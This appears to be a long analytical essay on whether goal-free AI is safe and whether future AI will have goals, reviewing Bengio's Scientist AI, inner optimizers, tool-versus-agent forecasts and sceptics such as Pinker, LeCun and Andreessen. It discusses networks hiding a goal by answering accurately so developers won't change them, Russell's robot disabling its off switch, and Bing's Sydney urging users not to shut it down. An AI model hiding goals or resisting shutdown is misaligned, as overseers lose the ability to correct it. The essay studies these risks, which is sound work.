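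Another objection is that a system able to form such a plan is already an agent, because it must understand its own abilities, imagine a future in which it acts, and judge that future better for the goal. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the ability to think about changing itself is part of what turns a tool into an agent. Others doubted that self-knowledge amounts to having a goal. They seem right, since a system could correctly estimate the effect of its own promotion and be indifferent to it. But the objection is much stronger for a system that searches all possible plans for the one that best serves a goal, because such a system has more than self-knowledge.

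If the objection succeeds, Armstrong's example doesn't refute the conditional claim, because the hospital's planner had a goal all along. But any general planner that can consider itself as a resource would then count as an agent, which makes it harder to believe that advanced AI will have no goals. If the objection fails, the hospital can still refuse the recommendation. But a truthful tool would have identified a real benefit of letting AI act, and many users would accept.

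### Goals that nobody trained for

A network might predict well during training while pursuing a goal of its own. Suppose two networks give identical answers to every training question. One only estimates probabilities, while the other has a goal and answers accurately so that developers won't change it. Both get the same score, so training doesn't directly favor the first. Their answers might differ only later, on a question such as whether a piece of code would copy the network to an outside server.

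Researchers call such a goal-seeking process inside a trained network an inner optimizer. Astral Codex Ten compares the problem to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, but it gave them a desire for sex, which they can now satisfy without having children by using birth control. Similarly, a training process that rewards accurate prediction can produce a system that aims at something else that was only correlated with accurate prediction during training.

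Bengio and colleagues reply that consequence-invariant training can't reward a network for achieving a hidden goal. The predictor also keeps no record of earlier questions while in use, which makes it hard to sustain a plan across many answers. Their design starts from a randomly initialized network and tries to stop aims from forming, whereas earlier oracle designs tried to confine a superintelligence that already had them.

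They also expect hidden goals to be detectable. If the explainer's statements sound good but don't support the predictor's answer, the probabilities assigned to the statements and the answer will be inconsistent, and training penalises that inconsistency.

However, they concede that the network may contain beliefs that nobody can put into words, so an inner optimizer could still go undetected even when the explanations are coherent. They respond that such an optimizer would have to make many coordinated errors about harm, which their safety bound treats as very rare.

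This response is weakest where one error is enough to cause a disaster. Bengio and colleagues restrict their argument to harms that require either many wrong answers or very large errors. But a hidden process might answer honestly for years and then modestly understate the risk of a single action by a powerful agent. If that one error were enough, an argument based on the number of coordinated errors would offer little reassurance.

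A system with a hidden goal is not a counterexample to the conditional claim, because that claim is only about systems without goals. But to rely on the claim in practice, people need to know that a particular system has no goals, and they can't establish that from good behaviour alone.

### Misuse, concentrated power and plain error

People could use a system without goals to pursue harmful goals of their own. A would-be dictator could use an honest predictor to find out which army officers would obey an illegal order and which newspapers would stay silent. The more accurate the predictor, the more useful it would be for this purpose. Fortune (2026) reported Bengio's view that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", which is one reason LawZero has appointed a prominent board to oversee its work.

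Fornasiere and colleagues likewise say that access to Scientist AI will need restriction and regulation. They are optimistic that a public version could be safe if users could ask only about facts and could not ask how people or other agents would behave. The second limit would stop someone from getting a drug recipe by asking what an expert chemist would do. It would also block the dictator's question about the officers, along with many innocent questions about customers, voters or patients.

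These limits apply to the public, but the system's owner can lift them. Bengio and colleagues include the concentration of economic, computing or political resources in a single actor, possibly a third party, among the harms a guardrail could screen for. But a government or company that wanted such power could leave this harm off the guardrail's list, and the predictor would have no preference either way.

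Unintended errors can also become more dangerous when many people rely on one system. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 1% chance of recommending a harmful drug. On average, 10 hospitals get the harmful recommendation, and the others can notice what went wrong. If all 1,000 share one adviser with the same 1% chance of error, the average is still 10, but there is a 1% chance that every hospital gets the harmful recommendation at once.

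The best reply is that a system without goals has no reason to hide evidence of its errors or resist correction. When doctors notice that patients are getting worse, they can stop using the drug and correct the system. This protects people only if they notice the mistake before its effects become irreversible.

Someone who hears only that AI without goals is safe could easily miss that the conditional claim leaves out misuse and most errors.

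### The claim that remains

A more defensible version of the conditional claim is this:

*If an advanced AI system has no goals, not even hidden ones, and people use it only to estimate what is true, under a sound rule for what to publish, it will not cause a catastrophe by working against them. People could still cause one by misusing it or by acting on its mistakes.*

This is still a substantial claim, because it rules out an AI that works against people, which most arguments about AI takeover assume. But it covers far fewer systems than the original claim. A language model that writes whatever a character would say doesn't qualify, and neither does a planner that searches for the most effective course of action. Chat assistants trained on users' ratings are doubtful at best. Scientist AI would qualify if its training works as intended and its operators don't build an agent around it.

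## From "AI has no goals" to "AI will have no goals"

The narrowed claim is reassuring only if the AI systems people build fit its description. Several well-known scientists and investors have argued since at least 2014 that fears of an AI takeover rest on a misunderstanding of intelligence or machines. Some of their arguments are good, but most don't support the forecast that advanced AI will have no goals.

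Three statements are easy to confuse here:

- Today's AI systems have no goals.
- Intelligence need not bring goals with it.
- Future AI systems will have no goals.

Unlike "AI has no goals," the claim "AI will have no goals" is a forecast. A writer can slip from the first to the second by changing the tense, without explaining why future systems should be like current ones. Even if AI has no goals now, later systems might.

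A writer can also wrongly infer "will not" from "need not". A house need not have a garage, but a buyer can't conclude that the next house on the street has none. Someone who is sure that intelligence need not bring goals can still think it 99% likely that advanced AI will have them.

### Why intelligence need not bring a drive to dominate

Some people really have held the view that the sceptics attack. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, written for the website Edge's collection of essays on thinking machines, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis (2015) predicted that such machines would be "ambitious, hungry for power".

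In the same collection, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) argued against predictions of this kind in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*. He defined intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and pointed out that this doesn't determine what the goal is. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he wrote. He argued that people like beating their rivals because natural selection is competitive, and that engineers don't have to copy that. In *We’re told to fear robots*, an excerpt in Popular Science from a 2018 book, Pinker compared the fear of conquering robots to a worry that jet planes, which already outfly eagles, will one day swoop down and seize cattle.

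Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a similar point about animals in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). Female Asian elephants are very intelligent and live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while orangutans are also intelligent but live mostly alone. The males of both species sometimes fight over females, so LeCun and Zador suggest that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The comparison is reasonable evidence that intelligence doesn't require a drive to dominate, but it doesn't show that intelligence can exist without goals, since an orangutan that doesn't seek dominance still seeks food.

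In *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, called intelligence and autonomy "orthogonal notions" and drew a two-by-two table of them. His example of high autonomy and low intelligence was teenagers drinking on a Saturday night. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go, has high intelligence of a narrow kind but almost no autonomy, since it can't decide to play a different game. Computer viruses aren't intelligent, but they can do great damage because they spread by themselves.

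If intelligence and autonomy are independent, a machine could also be highly intelligent and highly autonomous. Etzioni's own example of a being with both traits is his seven-year-old. The table therefore gives us good reason to doubt that intelligence guarantees autonomy, but no reason to expect that intelligent machines will lack it.

These arguments answer Hillis. They also lend some support to the conditional claim, since an advanced AI without goals is possible only if a system can be very intelligent without having any. But jet planes and AlphaGo can't settle whether every kind of intelligence is possible without goals. MIRI takes the opposing view that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as pursuing a goal, and neither example solves problems of that kind.

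### AI with goals that people set

LeCun and Zador describe goal-directed AI and deny only that it will have a drive to survive or dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills "in pursuit of a goal". Because AI never had to evolve a survival instinct, they argue, its intelligence can "serve whatever goals we set for it". They also imagine a third world war in which armies of superintelligent robots fight under human command. To win battles, those robots would have to choose their actions for their results, which makes them goal-directed.

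In their debate over the coffee-fetching robot, which began with this article, LeCun and Russell also assumed that AI would have goals. The debate was about instrumental convergence rather than killer robots in general, as The Next Web (2019) reported. In a version that Parlons Futur reposted, LeCun objected to the idea that designers would choose "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He was predicting which objectives designers would choose, and so assumed that they would choose some.

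The brain researcher Jeff Hawkins comes closer to describing a mind without goals. The opening chapter of his book *A Thousand Brains* divides the brain into old and new parts. The new part is the neocortex, the folded outer layer, which he believes learns a model of the world. He wants to build a machine version of the neocortex without the older parts, which supply drives such as hunger and fear. In a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that such a machine would have no desires, just as a map has no intentions.

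But in the same interview Hawkins described the map as "inert" until somebody puts it inside a system that does something. He said a complete intelligent system also needs a physical or virtual body, safeguards, and "some sort of goals". A smart car won't work out for itself what matters in driving, so its designers have to tell it. Hawkins also hopes to send thousands of robot engineers to Mars to build a habitat for people. His goalless neocortex is therefore one part of a machine that has goals, much as a predictor can be one part of an agent. Citing him for the forecast that advanced AI systems will have no goals would be a mistake.

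Pinker also assumes that AI has goals, and more than one, when he replies to another worry. The worry is that an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town because nobody told it to care about the people there. Pinker finds this absurd because he considers the ability to choose the action that "best satisfies conflicting goals" part of intelligence.

This reply also fits badly with Pinker's own principle that intelligence doesn't supply goals. An intelligent system could understand that its operators don't want the town flooded, but whether it acts on that knowledge depends on its goals. The engineers would have to make sure that those goals included the town's safety. Pinker thinks they would, since he expects them to test the system before giving it control of anything important.

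Pinker doesn't think goals are beyond machines either. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he explains purpose as a kind of control, in which a system acts to reduce the difference between the current state of the world and a goal state. A thermostat does this in a small way. By that definition, engineers have been building machines with purposes for a long time.

### Who makes the slips

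Pinker avoids both slips. He writes in the 2018 excerpt that nobody can promise a cataclysm will never happen, and his advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer, "Don't build one", assumes that someone could. His optimism about AI rests instead on predictions that engineers will build in safeguards and test each version, and that progress will be slow enough to leave time for both. The prediction about speed, which he made in 2015 when he called progress in AI "hype-defyingly slow", now looks wrong, but that doesn't make it a fallacy.

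He comes closest to a slip when he writes that a designed AI "could just as easily" think like a shmoo, a cartoon creature that happily cooks itself for people to eat. This goes beyond "need not" to a claim about how likely each outcome is. He gives no evidence for those odds in Popular Science's excerpt, and instrumental convergence is a reason to think they are uneven. Even equal odds would be dangerous, since they would mean a 50% chance of a ruthless superintelligence.

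Etzioni wrote in a 2014 essay that expecting AI to act for its own purposes is like expecting a calculator to "start making its own calculations". The University of Washington's computer science department published extracts from the essay in *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*. His claim is a forecast, but the evidence for it in the extracts is about programs at the time, which couldn't read elementary school textbooks or pass science tests for nine-year-olds. He did limit the forecast by writing that such things would stay hard for AI "for many years to come", but that is a claim about when AI will become capable, not about whether it will then have goals.

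Etzioni later cited a survey of AI researchers to argue against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply in MIT Technology Review, objected that he had not addressed what made Bostrom's book influential. The objection is fair with respect to the survey, because even a correct date for human-level AI would not settle what such an AI would do.

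Etzioni no longer makes this slip in his 2017 lecture, where he treats autonomy as something engineers can add and often shouldn't. He says that the nightmare of a weapon that flies across the world and kills somebody comes from its autonomy, not its intelligence, and he wants every AI system to have an "impregnable" off switch. He also imagines telling a digital assistant to reduce the use of his hard drive and finding that it has deleted a dataset that took years to assemble. The assistant in this example has no purposes of its own and does harm by carrying out his request.

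LeCun and Zador do slip from "need not" to "will not", but about domination rather than goals. They argue that AI systems "did not need to evolve a survival instinct", then say that an AI wouldn't want to take over the world, and end by promising that even in the worst case the robots "will remain under our command". Their argument rules out evolution as a source of a survival drive, but not other sources, such as imitation of people, training that happens to reward self-protection, or instrumental convergence. Elsewhere in the article they say only that an accidental takeover is "unlikely", which is easier to defend.

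Hawkins also forecasts that AI systems will never try to wipe people out, but he gives more of a reason. He says that he understands the mechanism he plans to build and therefore knows what it can't do. He compares it to a computer, which can't decide to add a register (a small memory store) to its own processor. If he is right about his design, this is a good argument about machines built to it, but a weak one about other people's machines. Developers of large neural networks train them without knowing in detail what they will learn, and have found behaviour that nobody specified.

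The comparison with a register is also weaker than it seems, because although software can't add hardware, it can do things the hardware's designer never imagined. Hawkins himself says that the builder of a computer can't predict its uses, which include viruses. He adds that certain things won't happen "unless we go out of our way to make them happen". Much therefore depends on what people deliberately do. Hawkins takes one such danger very seriously and warns people never to build machines that copy themselves.

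Of these writers, only Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, clearly makes the forecast that AI will have no goals. He calls the idea that AI will develop motivations of its own "a superstitious handwave". AI has no goals "because it's not alive", he writes, and he doesn't expect it ever to come alive. If the observation that AI currently has no goals is supposed to establish that it never will, this is a plain shift of tense. But the passage may contain an unstated premise that removes the slip:

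1. Only living things have goals.
2. AI is not alive and never will be.
3. So AI will never have goals.

This argument is valid, but line 1 is false if having a goal means choosing outputs for their expected outcomes. A chess engine isn't alive, but it still picks moves that lead to checkmate. Line 1 is more plausible if goals are felt desires, but then the conclusion doesn't make AI safe, because Russell's robot could disable its off switch without feeling anything.

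Andreessen's other main point is that AI is only "math" and "code", which people build, own and control. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, attacked the use of this argument against regulation at a conference in 2024. *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen's argument* (Hays, 2024) reports that Amodei didn't believe AI put humanity in any immediate danger, so a person can reject the argument without being an alarmist. *Aren't AIs "just math"?* (If Anyone Builds It), from an online supplement to a book that warns of human extinction, replies that human brains are "just chemistry" in the same sense, yet humans landed on the moon. The comparison shows that describing what a system is made of doesn't limit what it can do.

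Andreessen described AI as a technical development that responds to prompts (Fortune, 2023). This doesn't distinguish a tool from an agent either, because an agent may work for hours in response to a single prompt. Andreessen also envisions AI assistants that stay with people throughout their lives, "maximizing every person's outcomes". An assistant that did this would have a very ambitious goal.

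| | About today's AI | What intelligence need not bring | About future AI | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Etzioni** | It is not autonomous | Autonomy | People should be wary of making it autonomous | Tense, in the 2014 extracts |
| **Pinker** | No program has tried to take over | A desire to dominate | Engineers will keep it safe | None |
| **LeCun and Zador** | It has no survival instinct | A drive to dominate | It will serve goals that people set | "Need not" to "will not", about domination |
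| **Hawkins** | Not his subject | Any desires | It will have goals, but none that it invents | Extends a claim about his own design to all AI |
| **Andreessen** | It has no goals | Not discussed | It will have no goals | Tense, unless only living things can have goals |

### An argument from all software so far

The most charitable way to justify the step from "has no goals" to "will have no goals" is to treat past programs as evidence about future ones. On this argument, people have written an enormous number of programs and none has developed goals and turned on its makers, so advanced AI probably won't either. Pinker gives a version of it when he observes that none of the game-playing and image-captioning programs of the 2010s had "made a move toward taking over the lab". This is ordinary induction, like trusting a bridge because similar bridges have stood for decades.

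The argument needs a true premise. "No program has ever had goals" is false, because AlphaGo chose its moves in order to win. "No program has ever tried to take over the lab" may be true of the programs Pinker had in mind, but it is weak evidence about capable systems. If a program of that period had no goals, the chance that it would leave the lab alone was about 100%. The chance was about the same if the program had a goal that control of the lab would serve, but couldn't understand an elementary school textbook. Its good behaviour is therefore not evidence about whether it had such a goal.

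The more sceptics emphasise how limited past programs were, as Etzioni did in 2014 and Pinker did in 2018, the less they can infer from those programs' good behaviour about systems without the same limits.

The length of the record matters too. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how much an unbroken run should reassure somebody who starts with no idea how common exceptions are. If *n* programs have turned out to have no dangerous goals, the chance that the next *m* will have none either is:

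(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After 1,000 harmless programs, the next one has a 99.9% chance of being harmless. But the chance that the next 1,000 are all harmless is only about 50%, and for the next 9,000 it is about 10%. The forecast covers every advanced AI system, so even a long record supports it much less than it supports a prediction about the next program.

Laplace's formula also assumes that the new programs are of the same kind as the old ones. In his essay on tech prophecy, Pinker writes that the AI of his time worked only on problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, huge sets of training examples, an immediate and precise measure of success, an unchanging environment, and no need for step-by-step reasoning. He meant this as evidence that general AI was far away, but these are also the conditions under which his induction is reliable. A system that plans a long project in a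 changing environment meets few of them. If no past program resembles advanced AI in the ways that matter, *n* is zero, and the formula gives even a single new system only a 50% chance of being harmless.

Whether advanced AI is similar to earlier programs in the relevant way depends on why those programs had no dangerous goals. One possible reason is that they were made of code. Advanced AI will be too, but so is AlphaGo, which pursues a win. If the reason was that programmers wrote out each step, it doesn't apply to a network whose behaviour comes from training. If the reason was that developers saw no advantage in giving programs broad goals, the pattern will last only until they see one.

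The induction would be much stronger if researchers had studied many systems that were capable enough to act on a harmful goal, had opportunities to do so, and came from the same kind of training as the systems in the forecast. They would also need some reason to expect developers to keep using that training. A prediction that next year's calculators will have no goals already meets this standard, because engineers know how calculators work and nobody has a reason to change that. A laboratory that had trained and tested hundreds of powerful predictors of the kind Bengio proposes might eventually be able to make a similar prediction about its next one, but it still couldn't predict what its competitors would build.

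### The opposite slip

People who worry about AI can make the same mistakes in reverse. Hillis went from saying that machines could be ambitious to predicting that thinking machines would be, arguing that it is "in the nature of intelligence to grow". He pointed to governments and corporations as ambitious, partly autonomous things that people had already built. These show that people can create something with large aims, but they are weak evidence about machines because the people who staff them bring their own ambitions.

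If developers build an advanced AI that pursues goals, the sceptics' forecast that advanced AI will have none is false. But the arrival of AI agents is not evidence against their conditional claim that AI would be safe if it had no goals, because that claim is only about systems without goals.

Once AI agents have arrived, the total risk of catastrophe is just the risk in a world with agents. Their arrival doesn't show how large that risk is, or how large the risk would have been without them. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2% in a world with agents and zero in a world without them. Someone who had thought agents were 50% likely to arrive would raise their estimate of the total risk from 1% to 2% once they did. That doubling is serious, but catastrophe would still be unlikely.

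Even if advanced AIs are agents, it takes further argument to show that catastrophe is likely, and instrumental convergence supplies only part of that argument. An agent with a reason to seek control may also have stronger reasons not to, lack the opportunity, or fail. Russell's proof that the coffee robot will disable a person applies to a simplified world in which fetching coffee is the only source of reward. He called it a "toy" example and "a simple mathematical observation", as quoted in *Fetch The Coffee!*, a forum post about the debate. The proof doesn't show that every real agent will behave like the optimal robot in that example. A real agent may have been trained to accept correction, and may not be maximising anything so single-mindedly.

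Evidence about how agents behave is more useful than the fact that they exist, but it is easy to read too much into it in either direction. If an agent resists shutdown in an artificial test, that shows such behaviour is possible, and perhaps how often it occurs under those conditions, but not that it would succeed outside the test. Thousands of routine jobs completed without trouble are reassuring about routine jobs, but anyone who concludes from them that much more capable agents will be safe is repeating Pinker's induction about the lab, and has to show that the earlier agents could have done serious harm if they had been inclined to.

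## Predictions that developers would not build autonomous AI

Even if nothing about intelligence rules out goals, developers could still decide not to build machines that have them. Whether they do depends on what is easy to build, what customers will pay for and how careful the developers are. Several well-informed people made forecasts about this between 2012 and 2025. Almost all of them allowed for some agents, so their forecasts are weaker evidence than they first seem that advanced AI will have no goals.

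### Tools as the default

Karnofsky came closest to predicting AI without goals. He expected general AI to be a tool because practically all software could run as one and usually did. He also thought the trend supported him, since software was surpassing people's answers in one surprising new area after another while remaining a tool.

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives another reason, which Karnofsky held less confidently. Intelligence seemed to him to involve listing and scoring possible actions before carrying any out. If programmers can separate these steps, they can leave out the step that carries out actions.

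Karnofsky doubted two claims that many people had made to him: that general AI would come from a program rewriting its own code, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He argued that engineers could put a tool through a fixed number of rounds of self-improvement and end up with a better tool. He also expected that any software able to improve itself this way would already be useful as a powerful tool.

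Karnofsky's forecast gives no date or probability, and a "default picture" allows exceptions, so a single agent wouldn't refute it. It would be wrong if the most capable general systems usually carried out actions themselves. Karnofsky knew that some programs had an agent mode. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also just list its best answers with a score for each. If future systems could also just list options but hardly anyone used them that way, his forecast about what software usually does would still be wrong.

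Karnofsky's own account suggests how the default might erode. He thought people could gradually let a tool collect more of its own data by dropping particular human reviews once the tool had shown that it worked as intended. A company might start by reviewing 20 kinds of request, then drop one review every three months, each time after the tool had handled those requests without problems. After five years it would review nothing, even though nobody had decided to build an agent. Karnofsky was writing only about data collection, but a company could treat purchases or software updates the same way.

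Karnofsky later gave up a related belief. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he recalled assuming that AI experts had strong reasons for not worrying about the risk, and thinking that the difference between tools and agents was a good candidate. He changed his mind as he got to know AI researchers better and saw how they received Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and he concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise. This removes a reason for trusting his forecast about software, because he no longer thought that a body of experts had reached the same view, but it doesn't retract the forecast.

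### Little need for general agents

Drexler's forecast was that general agents would turn out to be unnecessary. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected very broad capability to come from a large collection of AI services, each of which does a limited task such as translating a document or designing a part. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI will gradually become able to automate every human task.
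2. AI research and development consists of human tasks, so AI will automate those too.
3. People will then be able to order a new AI service whenever they need one.
4. A collection of services that can always add another is as general as any single mind.

Suppose a city wants a system that inspects bridges. A development service would ask what the inspectors need, propose designs, and then build and test one. The city would get a program that only inspects bridges. The service that built it wouldn't need to modify itself or have any goal beyond completing the order.

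Drexler argued that such services could know a great deal and still be safe. A translation system might benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but developers would train it to turn one text into another quickly and well, so acquiring money or resisting shutdown would only waste effort. However, he expected that organisations or AI agents using these services might pursue power in the usual way.

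Drexler expected some AI systems to be agents. The report calls agents "a class of service-providing products" and says that people "will want AI systems that plan and act in the world". But he judged the incentive to build a general agent that keeps transforming itself without a fixed limit "remarkably small", because anyone able to build one could more easily build services that did the same work. He also argued that a world with very capable AI security services could withstand a hostile superintelligent agent, which suggests he thought someone might still build one.

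He also expected the advantage of fast reactions in markets and on battlefields to push people towards giving AI tactical control despite the risks. He saw little pressure to give up strategic decisions, because they have higher stakes, usually allow more time, and let people evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it. For example, a navy might let software aim a gun at an incoming missile, while its government kept the decision to go to war.

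These predictions are at least partly testable. Evidence against Drexler would include companies paying heavily for open-ended agents when narrower services could do the same work, or governments and boards beginning to let AI make strategic decisions. A coding agent that finishes an assigned job and stops would not count against him, because he expected such products.

Part of the model is advice, which is harder to test. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a January 2019 workshop, describes the model as "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". If developers build general agents anyway, the description is wrong, but that may be a reason to repeat the advice.

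In 2023, after language models had become widely used, Drexler thought his model still fitted the facts quite well. But he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and a single language model could provide many. This suggested to him that general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed. He still knew of no persuasive argument that they were worth more than a well-organised set of services, but he now thought people would probably develop them.

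#### Where the intelligence comes from

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argued in 2023 that tools and agents are specialised for different work and don't compete for the same role. His example was a stock-trading agent built on GPT-4. About 99.9% of the computing power would have gone into training the text predictor, which Barak called an "intelligence forklift". Only a little further training and some instructions would be needed to turn it into a trader.

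His reason was that a developer who wants to take 3.6 trillion training steps can't have the model act in the world and wait for a reward each time. If each step took one second and the steps came one after another, training would take about 114,000 years. A predictor can learn from existing text without waiting.

This is a good explanation of how developers built the language models of that time, but a less reliable forecast. A million copies of a model acting at once would cut the 114,000 years to about six weeks, if their experience were as useful as the same number of successive steps. Many rewards, such as the result of a simple code test, also take far less than a second to calculate. The 99.9% share could also fall quickly. If prediction uses 999 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses one, doubling the amount used for reinforcement learning ten times would make the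 two about equal.

Barak's claim would be weakened if developers used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for prediction, or if most gains in ability came from reinforcement learning. The arrival of agents wouldn't weaken it, because he agreed that people could build useful agents and did not claim that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. A small share of the computing power can still provide a large share of the control, as in the newsletter program described earlier, where the goal came from a few lines of code.

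### Caution as a brake

Developers might also see the value of agents but hold back out of caution. Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that it is widely considered extremely dangerous to let a computer act in the world before one is very sure that it will help rather than harm. He allowed that a race between rival teams might overcome this caution, but wrote that a programmer who took this risk to win would be ignoring conventional wisdom out of "shortsighted greed".

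Karnofsky drew a different lesson from this than the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, which was working on a theory of how to make an agent friendly to people. He saw no reason to expect a reckless programmer to use such a theory, since it would slow the project down just as ordinary testing would. He therefore recommended security measures instead.

The lesson is sound for the programmer he describes, but a company may launch an agent after months of testing because it believes the agent is safe. That company would want a good theory of safe agents, and security measures aimed at reckless people might not affect it. If respectable companies sold agents openly and the public bought them, that would also be evidence that the conventional wisdom Karnofsky relied on was weaker than he thought, or had changed.

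#### LeCun and the brakes

In the 2019 debate about the coffee robot, LeCun predicted that people would build safeguards into powerful AI, though his remarks could easily be mistaken for a prediction that nobody will build agents. He said that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a super-intelligent and super-powerful machine open-ended objectives without safeguards. He also discussed how people would train "autonomous AI systems" to behave, by adjusting part of what those systems aim for. His statement that essentially no AI system was autonomous referred to 2019, when in his view nobody had a good design for one.

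LeCun compared leaving out safeguards to building a car without brakes. He expected designers to correct a machine's objective whenever it behaved badly, as governments correct companies with laws and fines. If that failed, he said, they could build a second AI solely to neutralise the first. He thought the second AI would always win if both had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

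LeCun and Russell both used Facebook as evidence. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped choosing posts to maximise clicks once it saw the bad effects. Russell replied that Facebook had still put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. Both descriptions can be true. Facebook is a fair example of a company correcting a mistake, but it had years to do so, and the software did nothing to prevent the correction.

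Bengio, who also took part, asked how anyone could guarantee that nobody would release a dangerous AI. He thought greed was a more likely cause than stupidity. LeCun needs an answer to this question because his forecast has to hold for every powerful machine. The forecast would be wrong if a major developer released a powerful agent with a broad objective and poor safeguards, but an agent with good safeguards would fit it.

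#### Market forces

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that people will stay in control of AI mainly because of market forces. They argue that poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense". They expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

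Narayanan and Kapoor reject having a person approve every action as unworkable in most settings, because either the person approves actions without scrutiny or the company loses business to a less safe competitor. They favour letting the system run while limiting the damage it can do. A company might give an AI access only to the files it needs, stop it automatically when it passes a spending limit, make its changes reversible, and have it consult a person when it is unsure. They admit that letting AI do larger jobs from start to finish will be "an ever-present temptation", but expect the resulting loss of control to discourage companies from going too far.

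They also argue that companies will test a system on minor work before trusting it with anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone let it run a factory. This expectation is reasonable for clumsy systems, but less reassuring for a system that behaves well during testing and badly later. They regard that as an engineering problem that developers can work on with AI's help.

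Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They think safety helped to cause these results. The example is some evidence that carelessness can hurt a company's business, although Cruise failed partly because the authorities revoked its licence. It is no evidence that companies will avoid building agents. A driverless car is an agent, since it makes a long series of decisions on every trip without asking anyone, and the company with the safer agent won this market.

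They offer social media as a counterexample. The programs that choose what users see may have done considerable harm, yet competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely on them more. A car crash is easy to trace to a faulty car, but researchers still disagree about how social media has affected its users. Market forces are therefore likely to work best where an AI's mistakes appear quickly and are easy to trace. If an agent slowly made a company's records less accurate, market forces might not correct the problem for years.

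The essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis. That is sensible for an essay about business, but it means the argument can't support a forecast about all advanced AI. Armed forces care about winning as well as cost, and Drexler had already named the battlefield as a place where the need for speed would favour handing control to AI.

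Another objection is that companies may be unable to keep control of AI even if they have strong commercial reasons to do so. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, calls it "deeply wrong" to think that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs.

It would count against the essay if companies profited for years from agents that nobody supervised effectively, or if careless companies regularly beat careful ones. The essay also predicts that agents trained by reinforcement learning to pursue a single objective over a long period will be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings, so a very effective agent of this kind would be evidence against it. According to the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in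 2025 or 2026. One participant interpreted him as expecting AI that could run a whole company to arrive gradually, rather than never.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their broader view and are expanding the essay into a book. Their later essays listed in *At a glance* include one from February 2026 on the gap between what agents can do and how reliably they do it. In another, from August, they say agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. A system can be an agent without being reliable, so these essays are more relevant to how soon companies will trust agents than to whether anyone will build them.

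### Forecasts that agents would come

Other people predicted from the start that developers would build agents. One reader of Karnofsky's critique listed autopilots, guided missiles and high-frequency trading programs, and concluded that tools wouldn't remain tools for long, because people gain speed and ability by letting machines act. Another thought that people would build agents simply because they could, as they had built the atomic bomb.

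A third reader objected that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had built a cobalt bomb, a proposed nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radioactive fallout. This is a good reply to the idea that people build whatever they can, but the same reader conceded that such weapons need huge facilities and political backing, whereas an agent might need only widely available computers and the knowledge to build it. An agent that does useful work also has many more buyers than a bomb that would ruin the world.

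In April 2023, Ben West asked in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) whether anyone could yet say if Karnofsky's forecast or Gwern's had been right. Gwern had argued that AI systems limited to supporting people would be less intelligent and less valuable than agents. JP Addison answered that both sides had been fairly wrong. He said AI had become much more general than the tool camp expected but was "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had thought such generality would require agency. He still thought agents would probably come. Oliver Habryka disagreed that the systems of the day were so non-agentic, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and had tried to talk users out of shutting it down.

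Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, gave the clearest answer on 10 April 2023. He wrote that AI development was heading by default towards the kind of agent MIRI had feared, and that people would have to coordinate to avoid building it. He then said what would prove him "very wrong". Five years later, in April 2028, the most general systems would have to:

- still be basically autocomplete;
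- be unable to take a long series of actions, responding to the results, without a person in the loop;
- be unable to keep learning while in use.

He added that the reason must not be coordination to slow down work on agents. That exception is fair, because he was predicting what would happen without coordination. But the test is lenient. A system that could work alone for a week but learned nothing from its work would fail to meet the second condition, so he would not have to count himself very wrong, even though part of what he predicted had not happened. He didn't say what would prove him right. Systems that run for hours without a person have already appeared, so his own test can hardly prove him very wrong now.

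His later forecasts are easier to check because they have numbers. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, reported that agentic coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. The group tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR in the time a skilled person would need. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of this length's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which raises the expected growth over a year from about four and a half times to eight times.

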